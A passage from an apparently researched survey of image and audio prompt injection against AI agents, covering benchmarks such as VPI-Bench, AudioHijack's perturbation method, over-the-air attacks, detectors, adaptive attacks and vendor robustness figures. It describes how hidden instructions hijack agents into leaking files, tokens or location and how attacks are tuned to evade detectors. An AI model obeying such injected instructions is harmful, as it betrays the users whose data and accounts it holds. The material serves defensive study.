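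InkJect needs fewer conditions than Ghostcommit because the attacker gains access through the website itself, and no secret has to be sent back. It still requires a user to choose a repository containing the attacker's picture, an agent to open the picture while working, and permission to change or deploy the site. Someone must also put the site online without noticing that a page of basic information now has a login system.

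### Agents that work from the screen

Web agents and computer-use agents read text from strangers all the time, in adverts, messages and emails. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such text takes over an agent, using 306 test cases. The cases use working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client, with an instruction placed in each. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the first three and in a message or email on the other two. For example, the user might ask for the cheapest pair of glasses, while the pop-up contains an instruction to find a file with bank details on the computer and use it to fill in a form. In just over half of the cases, the attack aims both to leak private data and to perform an unauthorized action, such as deleting a file. In the rest, it aims to do one or the other.

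In 72% of the cases, the attack needed access to the computer itself, not just the browser. The researchers tested these cases on two versions of Claude using Anthropic's computer-use system, which works from screenshots. Three language models decided by majority vote whether the attack had succeeded in each run, and their verdicts matched human labels 95% of the time.

| Platform | Where the instruction appeared | Success, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
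|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Pop-up | 4.4% | 31.7% |
| Booking.com | Pop-up | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| BBC News | Pop-up | 0% | 16.7% |
| Messenger | Chat message | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Email | Email | 44.9% | 37.2% |

Claude 3.7 did worse than Claude 3.5 on all three sites with pop-ups, apparently because it recognized the attack less often. On Booking.com, it explicitly recognized the attack in only 16.7% of cases, compared with 64.4% for Claude 3.5.

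The paper's most striking results are for browser agents, which can't access the rest of the computer. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in every Amazon case, and attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 96.5%. These results are weak evidence about images, though, because the injected text was also in the page's HTML code, which browser agents can read directly. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, still carried out the attacker's task in 79% of the Amazon cases.

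The same problem affects the comparison between the two kinds of agent. Claude 3.7 fell for 31.7% of the Amazon attacks as a computer-use agent and 100% as a browser agent, a difference Cao and colleagues credit to Anthropic's protections. Those protections may explain part of it, but the two agents faced different test cases, and only one of them could get the instruction from the HTML.

The user's request also made a big difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to carry out the attacker's instruction 96.67% of the time when the task was to reply to emails, but only 16.67% of the time when the task was to summarize them. Replying to email already involves sending something, so an injected request to send something looks less out of place. The paper's main table gives 56.67% for Gemini on email, which is the average of these two rates and describes neither situation well. An attacker doesn't control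 the user's request, but can choose to leave an instruction in an inbox, where agents often have to write back.

All of these instructions were plainly visible. The study assumes that the user has walked away from the screen, which is reasonable for an agent whose main appeal is that it can work unattended.

EnvInjection, a 2025 attack later renamed WebInject, works without visible text. According to Cao and colleagues, it adds computed changes to a page's pixels as the browser draws it, to push the agent towards an action the attacker has chosen. These changes are harder to compute than changes to an ordinary picture, because the agent receives a screenshot rather than the original pixels, and the step between the two has no gradient. EnvInjection instead used gradients from a neural network trained to imitate that step. However, it tested only single actions, such as one click. Stealing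 a file takes several actions, with a new screenshot after each, and changes that work on one screen may not work on the next.

The security team at Brave, a browser maker, reported a related problem in Comet, a rival browser with an assistant from Perplexity. Screenshots handled by Comet could contain injections that were invisible to people. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes the team's warning that users logged in to a bank or email account could lose money or private data just by asking the assistant to summarize a Reddit post. The attacker needs no password because the browser is already logged in.

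There are fewer tests on 2026 models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plan actions for 7,488 tasks from six collections, including VPI-Bench, and 4,805 of those tasks involved something unsafe. In a closer look at 500 tasks, they counted how often a false or unsupported belief that mattered to an action led to the unsafe action. This happened 100% of the time with no protection, and 49.6% of the time when the only protection was an instruction to be careful. The 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent with no check between its beliefs and its tools has no way to stop. It is not the share of attacks that fool GPT-5.4. The tool-call test by Chen and colleagues is still the best source for that kind of figure.

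### Robots, drones and groups of agents

Some robots and drones now use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. An attacker can try to steer such a machine with a printed sign, because the model reads the sign along with the rest of the scene. Suppose a drone with a failing battery has to land on either an empty roof or a crowded one. If a banner on the crowded roof says that it is the approved landing site, the model might choose that roof despite the people visible on it. A sticker that makes a camera misidentify a stop sign causes a recognition error, but here the model reads the banner correctly and wrongly treats its claim as true.

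The 2025 paper *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues), short for command hijacking against embodied AI, studied attacks of this kind. The researchers searched for wordings that models were likely to follow and had another model turn them into signs. They tested the signs on systems for emergency drone landing, autonomous driving and tracking objects from the air, and then on a real robotic vehicle, and reported that their method beat earlier attacks in every case. The vehicle test shows that the signs can also work through a real camera. But the attack matters only when a language model makes the machine's decisions. If a car uses one only to describe the scene to passengers and steers with a separate system, the attack could at worst distort the description.

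An injection can also spread from one agent to another. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and kept pictures in memory. One altered picture, placed in a single agent's memory, made that agent behave harmfully and send the picture to the next agent, which stored it and did the same. If the number of infected agents doubled every round, it would pass a million after 20 rounds. All the agents ran LLaVA-1.5, so a perturbation computed for one worked on all of them. Agents built on a mixture of newer models would be much harder to infect, because perturbations transfer poorly between those models.

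### Have real attackers used image injection?

There seems to be no published case of a real attacker using an instruction in an image against a real victim. Ghostcommit, InkJect, the Comet findings and the Trail of Bits calendar theft were demonstrations by researchers, and the other results come from test environments.

Attackers have tried using hidden text in practice. Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, searched about 145 million items on GitHub, mostly bug reports, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They looked for text that the site doesn't display but an agent receives, and checked every likely finding by hand. They found 47 attacks. Of the 43 outside a project's front-page README file, 24 addressed an agent that the project ran, and 19 tried to steal secrets such as passwords and tokens.

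One of them, from July 2026, looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini CLI. Its invisible part instructed the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might expose it. The attacker named the agent's actual command tool, which suggests they had studied the project's configuration. This is another confused deputy attack, since the attacker tried to use the agent's access to a token that outsiders can't read.

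These 47 cases are evidence of attempted attacks, but not of damage. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Security researchers may have written some of the attacks. The study excluded tests that were clearly labelled and harmless, but counted any that sent data to an outside collection service, because a criminal could use the same service.

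Still, people willing to hide text from maintainers would have an obvious reason to try images. Removing the invisible comments before the agent reads a report stopped every attack in the replay, but that simple fix doesn't work on images. We can't tell from the search whether anyone has switched to images, because its detector checked only the text of each item and would have missed an image like Ghostcommit's.

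## How can sound carry hidden instructions?

Spoken instructions, like instructions in a picture, can get past a filter that only checks text. Sound also reaches a device more easily than a picture, which someone has to upload or open, because a microphone picks up everyone in the room, the radio, and the video playing on the next desk.

### Models without a transcript

In older voice assistants, a speech recognizer turned the user's words into text, and a separate program acted on the text. Some newer systems keep this design but use a language model for the second step. To control a system with this design, an attacker has to get the recognizer to transcribe a command, and a filter might find that command in the transcript.

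An audio-language model works from the audio encoder's vectors without needing a transcript, so it can use tone of voice, music and background noise, which a transcript mostly leaves out. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs. A continuous model passes the encoder's vectors through an adapter, which preserves fine detail. A discrete model replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list called a codebook, so the sound becomes a series of audio tokens. A hybrid model does both.

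A 15-second clip at 16,000 samples per second gives an attacker 240,000 values to change, compared with 150,528 in the picture from the first section. In a continuous audio model, a tiny change to any of the clip's values can slightly shift the vectors, but in a discrete model, many such changes disappear when the system picks the closest codebook entry.

Skipping the transcript also removes a point where a developer could check the input. The developer can still run a separate recognizer for safety, but it may transcribe only the innocent speech that a person would hear. Even a perfect transcript would only show what was said. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of audio agents on edge devices, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that recognizing what someone said doesn't establish who said it, whether they were talking to the device, or whether they have any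 right to give it orders.

An attacker can say the instruction out loud, mix it under other sound, or compute a perturbation that listeners don't notice.

### Instructions that anyone can hear

Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, added audible sounds to recordings and tested five models in four scenarios:

- *Interference*: a background sound misleads the model. With a toilet flush added, a model placed an ordinary conversation about a meeting in a bathroom instead of an office.
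- *Instruction*: the user types a question about a recording, and a voice in the recording asks a different one.
- *Context*: a voice makes a sexist remark, and the user then asks whether the speaker would be a competent engineer.
- *Judgment*: the user asks for a score, and a voice tells the model that this recording is the benchmark for top marks.

The table shows how well the models resisted without any added defence. In the last two columns, a score of 1 means the injection made no difference. The judgment scores are for rating audio quality.

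| Model | Interference resisted | Instruction resisted | Context score | Judgment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 26% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 32% | 92% | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| SALMONN | 64% | 48% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 94% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

No model did well at everything. GPT-4o-audio almost completely ignored the sexist remarks but answered the wrong question 97% of the time. This failure is less serious than it sounds because the injected questions were harmless and on topic. For example, the user asked about a program's limitations and the injected voice asked about its strengths. A model built for spoken conversation also has some reason to treat a spoken question as the user's.

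Models that were better at following instructions tended to be easier to mislead, although five models are too few to establish a trend. SALMONN's near-perfect judgment score may reflect a weakness, since Chen, Wang and colleagues list it as unable to follow spoken instructions. They describe Phi-4-Multimodal as highly robust to interference, but their table shows that it resisted only 19% of the attacks.

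Injected instructions succeed less often when spoken than when written, at least for two newer models. *Render Before Reading* (2026) converted the untrusted text in written injection attacks to synthetic speech and left the trusted instructions in writing. The attacks' success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni plus.

### Speech under other sound

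People would notice a stranger telling their phone to share its location, so an attacker might disguise the command and play it while the user is talking. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models. They wrote 200 pairs of requests, one from the user and one from the attacker, across eight settings such as smart homes and finance. They then turned each pair into speech and overlaid the two requests. The models had access to simulated tools, and another language model helped judge whose request they had carried out.

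The attacker in this study doesn't need the model's weights or any control over what the user says. The researchers boosted the hidden command so that it would survive the user's voice, and opened it with a phrase resembling a system notice. They disguised it in ten ways. Two used very high or ultrasonic frequencies, which exploit the microphone itself and belong to a later section. These are the results for the other eight, averaged over all the models:

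| Disguise | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Pulses | 75.50% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% |
| Dialect | 56.18% |
| Noise-like texture | 48.95% |
| Faster speech | 42.32% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 32.95% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.59% |
| Whisper | 5.77% |

The overall average was 49.37%, or about 43% without the two high-frequency methods. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model at 69.10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least at 26.95%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of users' requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. It may have resisted the hidden commands partly because it couldn't make them out or act on them.

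On average, the models completed 75.95% of users' requests without an attack and 25.22% with one. This disruption could make the attacks easier to notice, because a user who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has a reason to check what the assistant did instead.

To test what people notice, the researchers had 20 volunteers from their own laboratory talk to a Doubao AI Smartphone without knowing when an attack would come. The volunteers often noticed the pulses and similar distortions. When the attack used a dialect or foreign language, they tended to notice a voice but not understand it, so in a café the attack could escape suspicion. In a separate demonstration on the same phone, a barely perceptible high-frequency command made the assistant share the user's live location and text the link to the attacker's phone.

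### AudioHijack: a recording that works on any request

AudioHijack, the attack by Chen, Wang and colleagues, uses a computed perturbation instead of a hidden voice. For example, a user might upload a meeting recording that the attacker has altered and ask for a summary. The attacker can't see or change the request, which could also have been for a translation or a list of names. The altered sound could also come from an online video, a participant in an online meeting, or a file that an agent downloads on its own.

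Like the 2023 attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, AudioHijack works by making the model output a sentence the attacker has chosen. One target sentence was a promise to respond like a cat from then on. For a model with tools, the target was a tool call or a sentence leading into one. To compute the change to the audio, the attacker needs the weights of the model or of a closely related one. Making the older attack practical required solving three problems.

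To optimize the sound, the attacker needs to know how a small change to it would change the model's output. The gradient can't provide this when the system turns sound into audio tokens by replacing the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a codebook. Suppose the codebook's entries are 1, 2 and 4. If the encoder outputs 1.4, the system picks 1. If the attacker nudges that to 1.45, the system still picks 1, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to change the sound.

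When AudioHijack computes the gradient, it replaces the choice of the closest entry with a weighted mixture of entries. If the weights fall off with the squared distance, the entry with value 2 gets a weight of about 45% when the encoder outputs 1.4 and 47% when it outputs 1.45. From this increase, the attacker can tell that the nudge brings the sound closer to becoming a different token. When the attack runs the model forward, it still uses the single closest entry, as the real system would. The full method, called Gumbel-Softmax sampling, also adds random noise to the weights.

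An attacker may not know what the user will ask, and a perturbation computed for one request often fails on another. The researchers therefore optimized each clip over 100 requests, some typed and some spoken, and tested it on another 100.

The researchers also used the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In failed attacks, most of the attention went to the user's request and little to the altered audio, so they added a penalty that applies whenever attention to the audio falls below a set level. In a test on Mistral's Voxtral Mini, clips built for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the goal, while clips built for many requests worked on more than 77%. The penalty added 1 to 14 percentage points to the second group's success rate, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests.

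**Hiding the change.** Ordinary perturbations add noise, which can sound like an electronic hiss. AudioHijack instead changes the recording's echo. It cuts the recording into frames of about a fifth of a second and applies a short, adjustable echo pattern to each. The patterns start from the measured echo of a real room, and the optimization penalizes large departures from it, so the altered recording should sound as though it was made in a slightly echoing room.

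Putting these parts together, the attacker minimizes:

total loss = answer loss + α × echo loss + β × attention loss

For speech, the difference between the altered recording and a naturally echoing version had about 1/850 of the recording's power, compared with about 1/160 for the better of two ordinary noise methods. This comparison does not count the echo itself as distortion, though someone who knew the original might wonder where it came from. The paper uses computed measures of sound quality and includes no tests with human listeners.

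#### Results on open models

The researchers attacked 13 open models, of which nine were continuous, three discrete and one hybrid. They tried to make the models do six kinds of things: claim they couldn't hear the audio, refuse the request, state false information, give the user a phishing link, adopt a persona, or misuse a tool.

The first five goals were tested in 13,000 trials. Averaged over the models, the target sentence appeared word for word in 89% to 95% of trials, depending on the goal, and the intended behaviour followed in 84% to 94%. The exception was SpeechGPT, which showed the intended behaviour in only 15% to 42% of trials. Its codebook has 1,000 audio tokens, while the other two discrete models have more than 16,300 each. The researchers attribute the poor results to the small codebook, which fits the idea that finer-grained audio gives an attacker more options.

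Only three of the models could use tools. The attack made them run a web search of the attacker's choice or download a file 78% to 100% of the time. The hardest task, looking up the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker, succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending.

An attack can work by altering only a small part of a recording. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, the researchers altered 15 seconds of a longer recording to make the model respond that it couldn't hear. This worked 97% of the time for a one-minute recording and 58% for a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. Computing an attack took between half an hour and two hours on two graphics cards, so a criminal could easily do this.

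#### Results on commercial services

The researchers also sent altered files to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as paid services. The table shows how often the files produced the intended behaviour.

| Attacker's goal | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
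| State false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These success rates are striking because near-invisible changes to images rarely or never produced exact tool calls from the commercial models in earlier sections. But the attacker had a big advantage here, because Microsoft and Mistral publish the weights of these models or of close relatives. The researchers could therefore build the clips for Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini on local copies. They built the clips for Voxtral Small on Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model, and those clips succeeded less often for nearly every goal. They also sent only clips that had already worked on the local model, which raises all of these rates.

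So the results are a serious warning for services based on open models, but they provide little evidence about GPT or Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly between model families. They reported the problem to both companies and tried several defences, which a later section covers.

### Playing the attack through the air

AudioHijack delivers its sound as a digital file. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025, published at a 2026 conference), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues studied whether a perturbation still works when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. They used the weights of Qwen2-Audio to compute short bursts of noise that made the model output the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", either alone or followed by an order to delete the user's calendar events or send someone money.

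The bursts of noise worked every time when the researchers gave them to the model as digital files. The success rate dropped to zero when they played the noise on a Chromebook, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and gave the model the recording.

To fix this, they randomly distorted the noise at each step of the optimization, so that only changes that survived distortion would help. The success rate stayed at zero with time shifts alone and with time shifts plus background noise. Combining time shifts with random removal of frequency bands raised it to 70%, and using all three distortions raised it to 100%.

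The 100% success rate comes from a limited test. Each rate is based on ten runs of the model with different random seeds, in one arrangement of speaker and phone. The model received only the noise, with no speech from a user. It had no calendar or bank account to control, so a run counted as a success if the model wrote out the sentence. No one checked whether people would find the noise suspicious.

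The same team also tried just to disrupt the model's transcription, which needs less precision. In digital files, the louder of two perturbations gave transcripts with an average word error rate of 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar loudness. The attack also worked through the air. In one example, the model turned "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" into "Peter, look at the front of this dino". *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested another attack that only had to make transcripts wrong. When speech was replayed in a room and recorded by phone, the word error rate was 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for altered speech.

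### Why digital results don't carry over

| Study | Digital files | Through the air |
|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues | 100% | 0% at first; 100% after training on distorted sound |
| Liu and colleagues | 49.37% on average | 69% from straight ahead at half a metre; 28% from the side |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 79% to 96% on average, depending on the goal | Not tested |

Liu's physical tests apparently used a different selection of models from the file tests, so the 69% doesn't show that the attacks work better through the air than as files. Only the drop between the two angles is a fair comparison. The researchers also tried foreign-language commands on three models at distances of two to five metres, and 10 of the 12 attempts succeeded. Twelve attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that a disguised voice can work from much further away than half a metre.

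Echo is one of the main reasons why a computed perturbation fails when played in a room, according to *AudioJailbreak* (2025), a study of attacks on audio-language models. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so a reflection that takes a path 3.43 metres longer than the direct one arrives a hundredth of a second later, or 160 samples at 16,000 samples per second. The microphone records each sample mixed with a fainter copy of the one 160 samples earlier, and with many other reflections. The attacker can't compute the exact mixture without knowing the room and the positions of the speaker and microphone. *AudioJailbreak* therefore averages the loss over a range of room echoes, much as Sadasivan's team averaged over random distortions.

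The equipment adds its own distortions. A small loudspeaker plays some frequencies weakly, a phone's microphone picks up others poorly, and background noise covers the quietest changes. All this makes the attack more fragile. In the study by Sadasivan and colleagues, the original file still worked every time after a 20% change in its sample rate, but the version recorded through the air never worked after the same change. Preparing for the distortions can also take a lot of computing time. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports just over two days of computing for 10,000 optimization steps with all of its simulated distortions switched on.

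Instructions spoken in a foreign language avoid most of these problems. Speech can survive echo and noise, and developers train models to understand it under bad conditions. A perturbation depends on details that don't matter to speech, so the recording chain isn't built to preserve them.

Digital delivery can also degrade the audio, because websites and messaging apps often compress it. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) found that altered audio still worked after moderate noise and after AAC, a common kind of compression. MP3 compression weakened the attack more on the Qwen models, as did resampling to 8,000 samples per second, the rate of a traditional phone call.

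The survey by Wang and colleagues lists AudioHijack among physical attacks that account for playback and echo. But AudioHijack was tested only with digital files, and it adds artificial echo to disguise the attack. A real room would add a second echo, with unknown results. The survey's general conclusion that physical transfer "remains inconsistent" is a better guide to whether these attacks work in a room.

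### Have real attackers used hidden audio?

There seems to be no published case of a real attacker using hidden sound to hijack an audio-language model, although an incident monitor has recorded AudioHijack, as a later section explains. The tests on the Doubao phone and on Microsoft's and Mistral's services were demonstrations by researchers. Wang and colleagues find few studies that follow an attack from a spoken input to a harmful action.

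This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. If a service keeps transcripts but not recordings, an investigator might find only the innocent speech and an action that the user doesn't remember requesting.

An attacker today would probably choose an altered audio file over a hidden loudspeaker, because uploaded audio doesn't have to travel through a room and one clip can reach many users. Making the file requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one. Against a closed model, a nearby voice giving instructions in a language the user doesn't understand may be more practical.

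## Which defences against image and audio injection work?

No defence tested so far stops every kind of injection. For example, software that distorts a recording enough to break a computed perturbation will still leave a stranger's spoken command clear. Developers can clean the input, look for injected content, train the model to ignore it, or limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. The strongest case is for limiting the model's permissions, because this doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, but it doesn't prevent an attack from changing the model's answers.

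### Cleaning the input

A computed perturbation relies on many tiny changes working together, so if the system blanks out a random half of the picture, about half of their combined effect disappears. This damages the real content less, since a bus with half its patches missing still looks like a bus. Adding random noise leaves the perturbation in place, but the model receives a slightly different picture from the one the attacker optimized, so the changes may no longer produce the output the attacker wanted.

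Smoothing applies this blanking to many copies of the picture and takes the most common answer. Suppose blanking cuts the attack's success rate to 30% per copy. With 11 copies, the attack has to work on at least six, which happens about 8% of the time. At 10% per copy, it succeeds only 0.03% of the time. But voting helps the attacker if the attack still works on more than half of the copies. At 70% per copy, the attack succeeds 92% of the time.

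Yang and colleagues tested five defences against CrossMPI, their perturbation that makes a model answer a different question. SmoothVLM takes a vote over randomly masked copies of the picture, and DPS gives the model parts of the picture and a prompt to correct its answer. The table shows how often the attack still worked against each defence, averaged over five target models.

| Defence | COCO photographs | ImageNet photographs | Pictures containing text |
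|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 16% | 30% | 26% |
| Small random rotations | 17% | 29% | 24% |
| JPEG compression | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| SmoothVLM | 0.6% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| DPS | 29% | 39% | 25% |

Without a defence, the same attack worked on the COCO photographs at least 90% of the time, so even rotating the picture slightly helped a lot. SmoothVLM kept the attack's success rate below 5% for every model on the two sets of photographs, though the rate reached 9.8% for one model on pictures containing text. With DPS, the rate ranged from 0% to 72%, depending on the model and the pictures.

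JPEG compression weakened the attack on every model, so Yang and colleagues conclude that part of the perturbation lies in fine detail that compression damages. Resizing and rotation generally helped less, which suggests to them that the perturbation can survive mild geometric changes.

Smoothing was the most effective of the five, but processing eleven copies takes roughly eleven times the computation. An agent that takes a new screenshot after every click would repeat that extra computation each time. A mask can also cover the one digit the user asked about.

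Cleaning an image with compression or mild noise does little against an instruction that people can read, because the letters stay legible. A picture of a cat next to a document also stays recognizable. Shrinking an image can make a hidden instruction readable, as in the Trail of Bits attacks. The remedy is to stop shrinking images, or to use a method that averages every pixel in a block, and to show the user the version the model will receive.

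Chen, Wang and colleagues tested whether four audio distortions could help detect AudioHijack, their attack that hides a perturbation in a recording's echo. They rounded the samples more coarsely, changed the sample rate, filtered the sound, and rebuilt it from a simplified model of speech. They reasoned that distorting an attacked recording would greatly change the model's output probabilities. All four methods scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers think this is because the distortions don't remove the echo-like changes very well. If so, the distortions would also be poor at cleaning a recording.

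### Detecting injected content

A developer can extract the text from a picture, or transcribe a recording, and check the words for instructions. Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, built such a system for groups of agents. It extracts text from each picture, reads the file's metadata, looks for unusual patches, and blurs any it rates as untrustworthy. It also records where each piece of content came from, and a separate component checks the model's output for signs that untrusted content influenced it.

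The system detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for a keyword filter and 66% for a model with extra safety training. Keyword filters do badly because an attacker can reword "ignore your instructions" in many ways. The 94% is harder to interpret because it depends on which attacks were in the test, and a text extractor would do very well if most of them were printed text.

Different carriers get past different checks:

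| Carrier | Does cleaning help? | Does extracting the words help? |
|---|---|---|
| Text written in a picture | Rarely, if the model can still read it | Yes, but distorted letters got past scanners in DeepKeep's tests |
| Text revealed by shrinking | Only if the scaling method changes | Only if the scanner checks the shrunken version |
| Perturbed picture | Often | No, the picture may contain no words |
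| Symbols | No | No |
| Spoken command | Rarely | Yes, if the recognizer can hear it under other sound and knows the language |
| Perturbed recording | Depends on the attack; AudioHijack's echo seems to survive common distortions | Usually not, because the transcript may contain only the innocent speech |

After extracting the words, the software still has to classify them as an instruction or ordinary content, but some text is both, such as an email in which someone asks a colleague to send a report by Friday.

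Asking a model to make that decision hasn't worked well so far. When Chen's team had the audio model compare its own reply with the user's request, it caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. It missed almost every attack that made it refuse a request or claim not to hear, since those replies look like ordinary failures. A warning prompt with examples of injected recordings lowered the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attacker's goals. Zhang and colleagues got worse results with agents that choose actions from what is on the screen. They had GPT-5.4 judge proposed actions in five ways, and it approved 79% to 99% of the unsafe ones.

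Other detectors look for traces of the attack inside the model. Chen's team hid some of the audio tokens from the model and measured how much its output probabilities changed. At the best setting, with the threshold chosen to make the two error rates equal, the detector missed 21% of attacks and flagged 21% of clean recordings. Those rates would make it unusable in most products. If 100 of every 100,000 recordings were malicious, the detector would catch 79 of them and raise about 21,000 false alarms.

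The study's best detector was a simple classifier that learned to recognize how AudioHijack shifts the model's attention towards the altered audio. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. In a real product, where attacks are rare, a much larger share of the flags would be false. The method also needs access to the model's internal values, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

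### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Many defence papers report that the defence lowers the success rate of an existing attack, but that attack was computed for an undefended model. An attacker who learns about the defence can change the attack to get around it, usually by including the defence in the optimization. For a detector, this can mean adding a penalty that grows with the detector's attack score. For random masking, it means averaging the loss over masked copies of the input.

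Chen's team did this to their own attention detector by reducing how strongly the attack pulled on the model's attention, which made the shift harder to notice. The detector then missed 31% of attacks, up from 7%. The change lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points, a loss most attackers would accept.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in text. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

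When a defence is tested only against attacks that weren't designed to beat it, a failure is more informative than a success. The warning prompt failed against recordings made for an undefended model, so there is little reason to expect it to stop an attacker who knew about it. SmoothVLM's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the method would work against an attack designed to beat it.

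### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train the model to resist injection. They place generated injection attempts in the web pages, documents and tool results that the model handles during training, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. Unlike a text extractor, this training could in principle work on any carrier, because the model learns how to treat an instruction however it arrives.

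OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated system that generates attacks. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍's Chinese-language report on OpenAI's system card of October 7, 2026, gives robustness scores against indirect injection of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. These scores could be too optimistic because the tests also used the GPT-Red method, and a model may do better against the attack generator it trained against than against a human with new ideas. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, with a new system card dated November 17.

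Anthropic gives more detail about the number of attempts allowed. In its browser tests, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards only reduced this to 7.6%, but a newer set reduced it to 1.4%. The newer safeguards helped the company's other models just as much, cutting the rate for Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%. Much of the protection in the product therefore came from the software around the model. These percentages count individual attacks, so they don't show in how many environments at least one attack succeeded.

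The next table lists results by number of attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
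| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 results appear to come from different Gray Swan tests, so the drop from 33.6% to 2.0% exaggerates the progress. The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are comparable, and the drop between them is substantial.

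Opus 5 did even better in browser agents, where none of the attacks succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. This is notable because pop-ups easily took over agents in 2025, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the attack success rate is zero. If the true rate were 2.3%, a test of this size would still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes.

Progress hasn't been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for putting a reassuring headline over several declines, including that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was its most robust model so far on an outside injection benchmark.

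Comparing companies is harder because they publish different kinds of results. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. On its *FrontierBreach* page, the security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If true, this suggests that the model is hard to attack but not immune, though it could also mean that few others have tried.

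None of these figures separates instructions in images from instructions in text, and none covers audio. The closest to an image result is for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where an agent typically works from screenshots. The figure there was 57.1% even with safeguards, compared with 0% in the coding environment, so good results on text may not carry over to images. However, the coding environment was also more restricted, which may explain part of the gap.

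Training can also cause false alarms. 鲍 reports that in OpenAI's tests of other behaviour, the new GPT-6 models sometimes mistook an obstacle in the test for a prompt injection. An agent that did the same in ordinary use might ignore a genuine warning or an instruction its user wanted it to follow.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate
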